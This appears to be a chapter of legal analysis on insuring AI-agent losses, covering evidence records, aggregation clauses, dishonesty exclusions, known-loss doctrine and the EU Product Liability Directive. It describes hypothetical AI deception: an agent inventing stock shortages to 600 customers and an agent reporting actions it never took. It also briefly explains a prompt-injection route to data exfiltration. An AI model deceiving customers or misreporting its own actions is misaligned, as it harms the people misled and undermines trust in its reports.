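### Reconstructing the system's state

Leung and colleagues devised a framework called CER, for control, evidence and response, that covers what those records should contain. They distinguish reconstructing an event from reconstructing a state. For the lamp refund, the event is that the agent paid a customer $180. The state includes the instructions, documents, model version and permissions in effect at the time.

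CER scores each possible loss from 0 to 3 on control, evidence and response. The control score depends on whether technical limits kept the system within its operating envelope, the evidence score on whether records can show what the system did and why, and the response score on whether the business has insurance that fits the loss. A loss counts as ready to transfer to an insurer only if all three scores are at least 2. PocketOS scores 0 for control, 2 for evidence and 1 for response.

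Leung and colleagues list seven kinds of record. The table shows what each would mean for the lamp refund.

| Record | For the lamp refund | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and policies | The agent's instructions and refund limit that day | Retailer |
| Inputs and context | The chat, and the version of the returns page the agent retrieved | Retailer |
| Model and vendor | The model's version and settings, and any recent change | Partly the provider |
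| Tools and identity | The command to the payment system and the account the agent used | Retailer |
| Human decisions | Any approval or override by staff | Retailer |
| Output and action | The agent's answer and the payment | Retailer |
| Loss and claim | The lamp's resale price and the notice to the insurer | Retailer |

These records should let an outsider judge the claim without relying on the retailer's account. They don't have to allow an exact replay, which may be impossible once the provider retires the model. Leung and colleagues think an unalterable record of each run is usually enough. If the model's behaviour is in dispute, the retailer may need the provider to preserve the model or give an expert access to it. The retailer should get the provider to agree to this, and to produce logs after an incident, when it signs the contract. A business that uses AI inside someone else's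 software, such as an office assistant, can keep only the records the vendor lets it export.

However, chats contain personal data, and European privacy law limits how long a business may keep them. Leung and colleagues suggest keeping only the records needed for a claim, for as long as someone could still bring one, and replacing names with codes.

CER has had little testing so far. Leung and colleagues scored three incidents from public sources, but they have not checked the scores against a large set of real claims or measured whether different people would give the same scores. They also warn that if insurers start to reward high scores, businesses may keep only the records that favour them. Even a complete record can mislead. If someone has planted a false instruction in an agent's memory, the record may reproduce the instruction perfectly without showing where it came from.

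The scores can also set a higher standard of evidence than a dispute requires. CER classifies *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as "unreconstructable" for lack of records of how the chatbot worked, although Moffatt won with a screenshot. Air Canada might have needed those records to recover the money from the chatbot's supplier or an insurer. How much the retailer should keep therefore depends on the triggers in its contracts. Applying a clause about what the agent told a customer requires the chat and the dated returns page, while applying an exclusion for upstream failures requires almost everything in the table.

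### One loss or 400

Even when the cause is clear, the parties may disagree about how many losses it produced. An aggregation clause determines when several claims count as one loss. Suppose the retailer has a policy with a retention of $10,000 per loss, a limit of $1 million per loss above the retention, and a limit of $5 million for the year. One bad document leads the agent to give 400 customers the same wrong information about delivery, and each is entitled to $500 in compensation.

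If there are 400 losses, each is smaller than the retention and the insurer pays nothing. If there is one loss of $200,000, the insurer subtracts the retention once and pays $190,000.

For large claims the positions reverse. Suppose the same bad advice from the agent causes three bookcases to fall, and each fall leads to a $2 million claim. The insurer pays $3 million if the claims count as three losses, because the $1 million limit applies to each, but only $1 million if they count as a single $6 million loss.

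In general, for n claims of x dollars each, with a retention r and a limit L per loss, the insurer pays

- n × min(L, max(0, x − r)) if the claims are separate
- min(L, max(0, nx − r)) if they are one loss

up to the limit for the year. A policyholder therefore wants to join small claims and separate large ones. Neither side can know which kind will come when they sign the policy.

English courts have ruled both ways on whether losses with a common cause count as one claim. In *Lloyds TSB General Insurance v Lloyds Bank Group Insurance* (2003), a bank had paid more than £125 million to about 22,000 customers after its staff gave them bad pension advice. No payment exceeded £35,000, and the retention was £1 million per claim. The policy treated claims as one if they resulted from a single act or omission, or from a related series of acts or omissions. The bank argued that all the claims resulted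 from its failure to train its staff. The House of Lords disagreed, because the bank's liability to each customer arose from the bad advice that customer had received.

In *AIG Europe v Woodman* (2017), the insurer wanted to treat the claims as one so that its limit of £3 million per claim would apply only once. More than 200 investors had lost money in two holiday developments, one in Turkey and one in Morocco, and claimed over £10 million from the same solicitors. The policy counted claims as one if they arose from "a series of related matters or transactions". The UK Supreme Court considered the investments within each development related to each other, but not to those in the other development, so the limit applied twice.

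The number of losses therefore depends heavily on the word the policy uses to join claims. In *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), the House of Lords said that an event happens at a particular time and place, whereas a cause can be a continuing state of affairs. If the retailer's policy joins losses from one "event", each of the 400 conversations could be a separate event. If it joins losses from one "originating cause", the bad document is probably that cause. Under the wording in the Lloyds TSB case, the retailer probably could not join the claims, because it owes each customer money for a wrong answer, and the document is only the reason the answers were wrong.

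Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. American juries gave different answers for different insurers, partly because the insurers had agreed to different forms. Courts often look at how close together losses were in time and place, but Trout and colleagues think these tests suit digital losses poorly. The retailer's 400 customers live in different towns and used the agent on different days, but it gave them all the same sentence.

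Suppose the 400 conversations took place over four weeks, about 100 a week. The insurer's payment depends on how the policy groups them:

| Losses grouped by | Number of losses | Size of each | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 400 | $500 | $0 |
| Day | 28 | About $7,100 | $0 |
| Week | 4 | $50,000 | $160,000 |
| Document | 1 | $200,000 | $190,000 |

Trout and colleagues suggest that the policy should name the unifying factor, for example by stating whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset count as a single loss. The retailer's policy could provide that "all claims from answers that repeat the same false statement in the same version of a document are one loss". If the bad advice about the bookcases also came from a document, the rule would apply to those claims too, and the retailer would give up $2 million on them to gain $190,000 on the small ones. It might do better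 to keep its claims separate and negotiate a yearly cap on its retentions.

Invented answers are harder to group because they don't come from a document. If the agent offers one customer 15% off and another 25%, a lawyer could describe the offers as two inventions or as one tendency to invent discounts. The lawyer could go further and argue that a fault in the model was the originating cause of every false answer in a year, which would put them all under one $1 million limit.

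The retailer also has to keep its arguments consistent. It may want to prove that 400 small losses all came from one fault in the provider's model, so that together they exceed the retention. But if its policy excludes failures of the underlying model, that proof would give the insurer a reason to pay nothing.

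## Whose intent counts

Some clauses depend on what a person knew or meant. Insurers generally refuse to pay for harm their customers cause on purpose, partly because of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Leung and colleagues list the absence of intentional acts and moral hazard among six conditions that make a risk insurable. A supplier may withdraw an indemnity from a customer that knew it was infringing a copyright. These clauses assume a person made the decision that led to the loss, but when an AI agent causes the loss, there may be no such person.

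The table gives some common wordings.

| Clause | Common wording | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Expected or intended injury, in general liability policies | "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured" | The insured meant to cause the injury or, in many courts, was practically certain that it would follow |
| Known falsehoods, in the same policies' cover for defamation | "with knowledge of its falsity" | An insured published a statement, or had it published, knowing that it was false |
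| Dishonesty, in errors and omissions policies | "dishonest, fraudulent, criminal or malicious" acts | Actual dishonesty, and often a final court ruling that it occurred |
| Copyright indemnities | the customer "knew or should have known" | Knowledge, or facts that would have alerted a reasonable customer |

The requirement for a final ruling can matter more than the definition of dishonesty. Most lawsuits settle, and without a ruling the exclusion may never apply, even to someone who lied.

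### An argument for cover

Suppose the retailer tells its agent to sell more wardrobes. Over three months, the agent tells 600 customers that a wardrobe is the last one in stock, although the stock system had just shown it at least 40. The customers bring a joint claim for $250 each, or $150,000. The retailer's policy covers claims over the agent's errors above a retention of $25,000, but excludes "dishonest or fraudulent acts by an insured". The retailer's lawyer could argue as follows:

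1. The exclusion applies only to a dishonest act by an insured.
2. The agent is not an insured.
3. No insured meant to deceive the customers.
4. The exclusion therefore does not apply, and the insurer owes $125,000.

The first premise depends on the policy's wording. If the policy excludes "any fraudulent act" without saying whose, the insurer can argue that the agent's own act is enough. The insurer would then have to persuade a court that a program can be dishonest, which normally means knowing that a statement is false. The log is good evidence that the agent had the right number, but a court that reads exclusions narrowly would probably require a dishonest person.

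Even an insurer with a good argument against coverage may have to pay for the policyholder's lawyers. Policyholder Pulse notes that an American liability insurer generally must defend an entire lawsuit if any part of it is potentially covered. The customers would probably allege negligent misrepresentation as well as fraud, because negligence is easier to prove.

The second premise is stronger. Policies usually define the insured as the company, its directors and its employees. Some add the company's "agents", but in law an agent is a person who acts for another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose statements of English law are influential but not binding, took a similar view in July 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports its conclusion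 that an AI system is not a legal person, so a business cannot be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee. The business can still be liable for its own carelessness, or for an employee who misuses AI.

If the agent is only an instrument, however, its statements are the retailer's own. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* reasoned similarly. PYMNTS reports that since January 2026, a business sued in California over an AI system that it built, changed or used has not been allowed to defend itself by blaming the system.

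Not every court has held a company to its chatbot's words. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* describes a Chinese case in which a chatbot gave a user named Liang the wrong location for a university campus and promised 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost at first instance. One difference is that Liang was using a general AI platform, while Moffatt was asking an airline about its own fares. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English authority decides whether an AI system can make a statement on behalf of a legal person.

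But a rule that attributes the agent's words to the retailer does not establish what the retailer knew or intended. Under that rule, the retailer has told 600 customers something false, though perhaps nobody who works there knew it.

Treating the agent as an employee might not help the insurer either. In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), a builder's employee had sexually abused a student at a school where the builder was working. The student accused the builder only of careless hiring and supervision, and the California Supreme Court held that the abuse could still be an accident from the builder's standpoint. If an employer can be covered for an employee's deliberate wrong, it is hard to see why an innocent retailer should lose cover because its agent lied.

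That leaves the third premise, which depends on the facts. Courts have begun to consider whose knowledge counts when a machine makes a contract or a false statement.

### *Quoine v B2C2*

The leading case on contracts between machines is *Quoine v B2C2* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those offers. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped making new offers, and by 19 April very few offers were left. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

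The best price came from B2C2, another trader. Its program normally based its prices on other offers on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had put in a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few offers. The market rate was about 0.04. The programs made 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate before anyone noticed. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

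Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because B2C2 knew the buyers were mistaken about the price. Since no one at B2C2 had known about the trades, the court considered what Boonen knew. His program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so it did only what he had programmed it to do. The court asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that.

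The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To know of the buyers' mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". The appeal court accepted these findings and held that the trades were valid. (It also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, and not about a term of the contract, which would have defeated Quoine's main argument anyway.)

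This test gives a strange result for a trained model. A court that looks only for the purpose of the person who wrote the behaviour will never find an intention to deceive, however often the agent lies. Nobody wrote an instruction to invent shortages of wardrobes. The provider's engineers trained a general model, and the retailer's manager asked for more sales. In *Quoine*, by contrast, the court could find the number 10 in B2C2's program and ask Boonen why he had put it there. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, calls the case relatively easy because anyone could check the programmer's knowledge against the software.

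Two parts of the judgment are more useful for trained models. The court considered what people knew up to the moment of the contract, so someone who learned of the problem after writing the program, and kept it running to profit from other people's mistakes, could not rely on their innocence at the start. The court also asked about the type of mistake, because "programmers are not expected to be prophets". A manager's knowledge that the agent invents shortages therefore counts even if the manager does not know which customer it will mislead next.

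One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, would have asked instead whether a reasonable and honest trader, observing the circumstances, would have concluded that the trade could only be the result of a fundamental error. In the speech *Adapting Commercial Law for the Advent of AI*, Jeyaretnam (2026), president of Singapore's international commercial court, notes Mance's suggestion that this test may suit truly autonomous systems better, but stresses that the case did not involve one.

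In the wardrobe example, the equivalent question is what an honest shop manager watching both the chat and the stock screen would have done. The manager would certainly have stopped the message. But that shows only that the retailer failed to supervise its agent, and an exclusion for dishonesty isn't meant to remove cover for poor supervision.

### *Walters v. OpenAI* and *Starbuck v. Google*

*Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case decided in Georgia in May 2025, concerned fault for a false statement. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it said it could not open the link, but after two more attempts it produced a summary accusing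 Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as fact. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no loss.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make false statements. Cason rejected this because it would make OpenAI liable "no matter the care it took" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and he had none. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Cason found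 no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output was probably false.

If courts applied the same reasoning to a dishonesty exclusion, the retailer's third premise would usually hold. Knowing that a model sometimes makes false statements is different from knowing that a given statement is false. (Whether a business should expect a known rate of errors is a question of foreseeability.)

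*Walters* is rather weak authority, though. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the claim was so poor that the decision offers only limited guidance. The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that the decision leaves open what happens when users don't realise that a statement is invented. The wardrobe customers are in that position, because they had no reason to doubt a shop's account of its own stock.

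A Delaware court considered a stronger claim in July 2026 and refused to dismiss it (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Robert Starbuck, an activist, alleges that Google's AI tools invented sexual assault accusations and a criminal record, among other things. He first complained publicly in December 2023, and he wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements made after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October.

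Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams noted that Cason had ruled after both sides gathered evidence. At this earlier stage, Starbuck only had to show that he might succeed. The letters might have identified the false statements and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and those people might have done nothing. To win, Starbuck will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. He will also have to "bring home" that state of mind to the responsible individuals, so showing that somebody at Google had read a complaint will not be enough.

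Adams also allowed Starbuck to rely, for now, on a statement by Google's AI that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, this is poor evidence, because a model can generate a false admission as easily as a false accusation. The letters matter much more because they may show what particular people knew and when.

### The executive who knew

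Suppose that at the end of the second month, the retailer's sales director reads a report that the agent has been inventing shortages. Wardrobe sales are up, so she leaves the agent running. From that day the third premise is very hard to defend, because she is an insured who knows what the agent is telling customers and has decided to profit from it. The UK taskforce's statement supports the same conclusion. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the tort of deceit requires a developer or user who intended the false output or was reckless about it.

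Other states of knowledge are less clear:

| What people at the retailer knew | Does the third premise hold? |
|---|---|
| Nobody had read the chats | Yes, unless they avoided reading them on purpose |
| The director had read that such models sometimes deceive people | Probably, on the reasoning in *Walters* |
| A junior analyst had seen the invented shortages but told nobody | It depends on whose knowledge the policy counts |
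| The director knew about the shortages and left the agent running | No, from the day she knew |
| The director told the agent to invent shortages | No |

Agency law often treats what employees learn on the job as the company's knowledge, so what a junior analyst knows could count. Defamation law looks to the state of mind of the people responsible for the statement. Many insurance policies are narrower and count only the knowledge of named officers, such as the chief executive and the general counsel. If a policy lists only those two, even the sales director's knowledge might not count against the company.

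The date the director read the report also matters. The agent misled 400 customers before then and 200 afterwards. If the exclusion removes only the later losses, $100,000 of the claim is still covered and the insurer owes $75,000. If it removes any claim that involves dishonesty, the insurer owes nothing, although two-thirds of the harm happened while everyone at the retailer was innocent.

### Three ways to draft the clause

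The parties could agree to treat the agent's acts and statements as the retailer's own, and to assume the retailer had whatever intent an employee would have had in doing the same. This rule is simple and fits the direction some courts are taking. DLA Piper (2026), commenting on a German case, sees a possible trend towards holding companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell people. The rule also puts the loss on the business that set the sales target and kept the profits, which gives that business a reason to check what its agent says.

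In an insurance policy, though, the clause would remove cover that the retailer thought it had bought. An employee who saw 40 wardrobes on the screen and wrote "last one" 600 times would be lying, so the retailer would bear the whole $150,000 even if nobody there knew. It might be unable to pass the loss on, because Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that standard indemnities don't typically extend to an AI agent's acts. A better clause would attribute the agent's statements to the retailer, but not an intention. That works well in the retailer's terms with its customers, who care whether the statement was true and not who believed it.

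Alternatively, the policy could provide that nothing the agent does is an intentional or dishonest act of the insured. The retailer would keep its cover, and no court would have to decide what a language model intended. But the clause would also protect the sales director who knew. California law would limit that protection, because the state's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying for a loss caused by the insured's wilful act.

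This wording also gives the retailer a reason to take less care. Suppose it makes a profit of $100 on each wardrobe and none of the 600 customers would otherwise have bought one. The invented shortages earn it $60,000. Without insurance, it pays $150,000 in claims and loses $90,000 overall. With insurance, it pays only the $25,000 retention and makes $35,000, before any rise in its premium. If the insurer paid only half of the loss above the retention, the retailer would lose $27,500 and would have a reason to stop the agent.

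An insurer could add an exception for acts that a named officer knew about, but officers might then avoid reading the logs. The Singapore court described deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as equivalent to actual knowledge, but an insurer would have to prove that the officers did so deliberately. A more practical condition would require the retailer to check a random sample of chats every month and would treat the officers as knowing the results.

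The third approach is to define deception by features that anyone can observe:

> A False Report is a statement by the agent to a customer that contradicts a record the agent retrieved in the same chat, or that describes an action by the agent that the log does not show. This definition applies regardless of what any person or system knew or intended.

Each message about the last wardrobe is a False Report because the stock record in the log contradicts it. A confirmation of a courier that the agent never booked is also a False Report. The parties do not need an expert on the model's reasoning, and a program could often find the errors.

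The definition covers some innocent mistakes, such as an agent reading the stock figure for the wrong colour, and misses some real deception. "These are selling fast" may mislead a customer without contradicting any record, and an agent that never opens the stock system cannot contradict it. The contract would therefore need to require the agent to check stock levels before making any statement about them. Researchers who study deception might find the definition crude because it does not distinguish lies from mistakes.

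That does little harm if the parties use the definition as a trigger for cover, because the retailer wants protection from both lies and mistakes. But if they use it as an exclusion, the retailer would lose cover for honest errors. It would probably be better to use False Reports as the trigger and keep a separate exclusion for dishonesty by named people.

The retailer could still neglect to monitor an agent whose false statements were profitable. To prevent this, the policy could stop covering a type of False Report 30 days after the log shows the twentieth example, whether or not anyone has read the log. At 200 a month, the agent makes its twentieth false statement about wardrobes on the third day, so cover ends on day 33, after about 220 customers. Their claims come to $55,000, of which the insurer pays $30,000. With a 10-day period, the claims would total less than the retention and the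 insurer would pay nothing. The parties would have to bargain over the length of the period, but neither would have to prove what the sales director was thinking.

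## Foreseeable errors

A business may know that its agent will sometimes mislead people, even if it does not intend this. The retailer checks a sample of answers every month, so it has a fair idea how often they are wrong. That knowledge can help or hurt the retailer depending on the legal rule, because insurance, contract, negligence and product liability law use foreseeability for different purposes.

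### Four rules about foresight

Insurers pay only for fortuitous losses, which are losses that depend on chance as far as the parties know. A related rule bars cover for a "known loss", meaning one the insured already knew about when the policy began. The ALI Adviser, a website about the American Law Institute's work, gives the example of a homeowner who asks for flood insurance while water from a burst pipe rises around his ankles.

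In contract law, foreseeability limits what the victim of a breach can recover. The leading case is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). The crankshaft of a mill in Gloucester broke, and the owners hired a carrier to take it to Greenwich as the pattern for a new one. The carrier was late, and the owners sued for the profits they lost while the mill stood idle. The court limited recovery to losses that arise naturally from a breach and losses that both parties, when they made the contract, could have contemplated as the probable result of a breach. The lost profits fit neither category, because many mills would have had a spare shaft and the carrier had no reason to think this one did not.

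If the retailer's provider breaks a warranty, mistaken refunds are a natural result. But suppose the agent gives a hotel the wrong delivery date, the hotel opens without beds, and the retailer has to pay it $40,000. The provider could argue that this loss is too remote unless the retailer had told it about such customers before signing. Even then, an exclusion of "consequential loss" could still block the claim, because English courts have traditionally read that phrase as covering exactly those losses that depend on special knowledge, although some judges have questioned that reading.

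In negligence, a business is liable only if it owed the injured person a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care. It generally owes no duty to guard against harm that nobody could foresee, and not every foreseeable harm calls for a precaution. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit out of a ground struck a woman in the road. Players had hit balls out about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the risk was too small to make the club negligent. A retailer whose AI agent gives dozens of wrong answers a month could not argue that the risk of error was so small.

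Product liability depends on whether a product was safe enough in the ways people could be expected to use it. Under the EU's rules, it does not matter how careful the maker was.

| Rule | What someone must have known or foreseen | When | Effect of a known error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuity, in insurance | That the loss had happened or was certain | When cover begins | May hurt the retailer's claim |
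| Remoteness, in contract | That a breach would probably cause this kind of loss | When the parties sign | Helps the retailer recover from the provider |
| Duty and breach, in negligence | That carelessness could harm someone | Before the harm | Hurts the retailer if a customer sues |
| Defect, in EU product liability | How people would use the product | At release, or until the maker gives up control | Hurts the maker, by making an error harder to call undiscoverable |

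A single email can therefore help the retailer in one dispute and hurt it in another. Suppose that after a trial month, the retailer writes to the provider that the agent makes about two errors a month that cost the retailer $300 each. If the provider later breaks its warranty, the email is good evidence that the provider contemplated such losses. If a customer sues the retailer, her lawyer will use the email to show that the retailer knew about the errors and kept the agent running. An insurer may cite it as proof that the loss was known before the policy began.

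### Two losses a month

Suppose that 0.5% of the agent's 10,000 monthly answers are wrong and that one wrong answer in 25 costs the retailer $300. The retailer should expect 50 errors a month, two of them costly. Each answer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a costly one. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one costly error in a month is

1 − (1 − 0.0002)^10,000 ≈ 1 − e^−2 ≈ 86%

The retailer expects 24 costly errors a year, and its chance of having none is about 1 in 26 billion. In about 96% of years there will be between 15 and 34, costing $4,500 to $10,200 in total, but nobody can predict which customer will get the next one.

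A fleet of delivery vans presents the same puzzle. If the retailer has 50 vans and each has a 10% chance of an accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is 99.5%. Each collision is still an accident, and insurers routinely sell fleet policies.

Shoplifting is even more regular, with large shops losing stock to thieves every week. Most shops treat small thefts as a running cost rather than insure against them. The losses are so steady that insurance would mostly pay back the shop's own premiums, less the insurer's expenses. They are also hard to prove, and crime policies often exclude losses that appear only in a stock count. Neither reason depends on whether a theft is accidental from the shop's standpoint.

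Each of the agent's $300 errors depends on chance, so in law it is like a van accident. But the cost of these errors is like that of shoplifting, so insuring them one by one makes little sense.

### Can a business insure errors it has measured?

An insurer could argue that a published error rate removes the element of chance. The retailer knew when it bought the policy that the agent would make about 24 costly errors that year. On this view, the resulting losses were known losses because the retailer could budget for them.

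The Arizona Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in September 2026, in *Industrial Park Center v. Great Northern Insurance* (2026). A fish company's use of water and salt had damaged the building it rented. In 2010 the owner made many of the repairs its engineers recommended, but omitted a waterproof floor coating and some other measures. Similar damage appeared in 2021. A federal trial judge found the damage "reasonably foreseeable and almost certain to occur", and therefore not fortuitous.

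The Arizona court chose a test that is much harder for insurers to meet. Under this test, a loss is non-fortuitous only if the insured knew, when cover began, that the event causing it had already happened, was in progress or was certain to happen because "no material contingency remained". The judges wrote that a test of reasonable foreseeability could create a whole class of uninsurable risks. For example, a business is negligent only if it could have foreseen the harm, so a liability policy that excluded all foreseeable harm would pay for almost no negligence.

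Under this test the retailer's position is strong. A loss occurs only if a customer asks a question, the agent answers it wrongly, and the mistake costs money. New York law leads to the same result, because the insured must have known of the loss itself and not merely the risk of one, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The unknown of known losses*. The wording of many general liability policies is even narrower. Claims Journal's *Some Knowledge Isn't Enough to Trigger Known-Loss Exclusion* (2016) describes a mason who knew, before he bought his policy, about cracks in stonework he had installed. A federal appeals court held that knowing about the cracks did not amount to knowing about the damage to the deck posts. By the same reasoning, a retailer does not know about next year's errors just because it knows about last year's.

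Other courts are less generous to policyholders. PropertyCasualty360's *Policyholders beware the known loss doctrine* (2014) compares two companies that faced possible liability for pollution and got opposite results in different courts. It also quotes California's Supreme Court, which distinguished awareness of a risk from "knowing or believing the event is highly likely to occur". In Illinois, under *Outboard Marine v. Liberty Mutual* (1992), an insured loses cover if it knew or had reason to know of a substantial probability of loss, which an 86% chance every month appears to be.

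But the Illinois rule does not apply if the parties meant to cover the known loss, so the retailer should tell the insurer its error rate before buying the policy. Britain's Insurance Act 2015 also requires a business to disclose the material circumstances it knows about, so hiding the rate is riskier than disclosing it. Treating every measured error rate as a known loss would reward businesses that never checked their agents.

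Once the insurer knows the error rate, it can account for predictable errors when it sets the retention and the price. Suppose the policy covers only annual losses above $10,000. At the known rate, the insurer would pay in about three years out of 100, at an average cost of roughly $22 a year. The retailer would in effect insure itself against ordinary errors and buy cover against a rise in the rate. If a bad update raised the error rate to 15% for a month, costly errors would rise from two to 60, and that month alone would cost $18,000.

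Leung and colleagues take a similar view of hallucination and treat its losses as "individually random conditional on deployment volume". Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use performance test scores as a partial substitute for claims records when they set prices. They also warn that AI changes too fast for conventional actuarial models, and estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. An error rate measured in January may therefore be a poor basis for a price in December. Insurers would have reason to measure the rate again, but the change hardly makes the losses less accidental.

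### A known defect left unfixed

This reply works for errors that occur at random, but it is much weaker for an error that occurs every time. Suppose the retailer discovers in June that its agent wrongly tells everyone who asks that clearance sofas are returnable. Twenty customers a month ask, and each wrong answer costs $300. Correcting the agent's instructions would take an hour, but the retailer leaves them unchanged and renews its insurance in July.

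These 20 errors barely affect the monthly score, adding only 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. But the retailer knows what the agent will say, and the only remaining contingency is whether anyone will ask. Since 20 people asked last month, a court could easily decide that this contingency is not material. Insurance Journal (2003) describes a Texas case, *Two Pesos v. Gulf Insurance* (1995), in which a business kept copying a competitor's distinctive look after a court had ordered it to stop. An appeals court held that the resulting liability was not fortuitous.

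A problem that the insured has only partly fixed is harder to judge. The owner of the Arizona building had made some repairs and skipped others, and the state's Supreme Court left the trial court to apply the new test to those facts.

A policy could separate random errors from known defects with a test:

> A Known Defect is a question to which the agent gives the same wrong answer in at least 50 of 100 test runs. The retailer must run this test within seven days of any report of a wrong answer. The insurer does not pay for errors that a Known Defect causes more than 14 days after the test.

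At 50 cents an answer, each test of 100 answers costs $50. The agent would get the question about clearance sofas wrong in nearly every run, while a random error would seldom recur. The duty to test stops the retailer from keeping its cover by choosing not to find out about an error. The threshold of 50 is arbitrary, and an insurer might reasonably ask for 20. The parties should also test several wordings of the question, because an agent can answer one correctly and fail on another.

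Some known weaknesses lie in a system's design and cause no loss until someone exploits them. Leung and colleagues discuss the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, takes in material from untrusted sources and can send messages to outsiders. An attacker can hide instructions in that material and make the agent send the data out. Because the loss results from a choice of configuration, Leung and colleagues think it is hard to reconcile with the requirement of fortuity. They recommend that the business first remove one of the three features and treat insurance as a second step.

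### The EU Product Liability Directive

Foreseeability has a different role in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Product Liability Directive. The directive applies to products, including software, placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless.

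The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does not cover most of the retailer's losses. It covers death and personal injury, property damage and data loss, but not property used only for business or data used for business. Its preamble rules out liability for purely financial loss, so a $300 billing error gives a customer no claim under the Directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this gap with JPMorgan Chase's warning in October that customers who give an AI agent their bank login will bear any losses themselves.

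A customer could claim under the Directive if they were injured by a bookcase that the agent had said did not need fixing to the wall. Developing the agent for its own use is enough to make the retailer a manufacturer. The model provider could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, and the customer could claim full compensation from either company.

The preamble says that information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product, so the retailer would probably argue that it had supplied information. The customer would reply that the harm came from running software, which is a product. Her argument seems better, because the agent composed the answer for her, while the text of an e-book is fixed before anyone buys it. But a court could reasonably disagree.

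A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large is entitled to expect. Customers do not have to accept dangerous advice from a shop's chatbot about furniture the shop sold them just because most people know that chatbots make mistakes. The retailer could not defend the dangerous answer by showing that 99.5% of the chatbot's other answers were right.

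Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect arose after the sale, but not if the defect is in software the manufacturer still controls, which it does for as long as it can supply updates.

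The manufacturer may still escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the retailer's own ignorance is not a defence. With so much published research on false answers from language models, the defence looks weak for errors of that general kind, though it might succeed for a new kind of failure. Countries can also vary the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products.

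The rules may take effect unevenly across the EU. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had put the Directive into national law: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers also disagree about whether to revive separate liability rules for AI.

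### Foreseeable misuse

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for the Directive referred to "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse" (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, 2022), but the final article mentions only use. The preamble still counts some misuse, if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a mistake by someone who is not concentrating. This probably covers a customer who asks the support agent whether she can stand on a coffee table to change a light bulb, even though the retailer built the agent to answer questions about orders.

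The EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, including other AI. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse and describe them in their instructions. The retailer's support agent is probably not high-risk, but its résumé screener probably is. The screener's supplier should anticipate, for example, that a manager might use its scores to choose which employees to dismiss. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and similar systems, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

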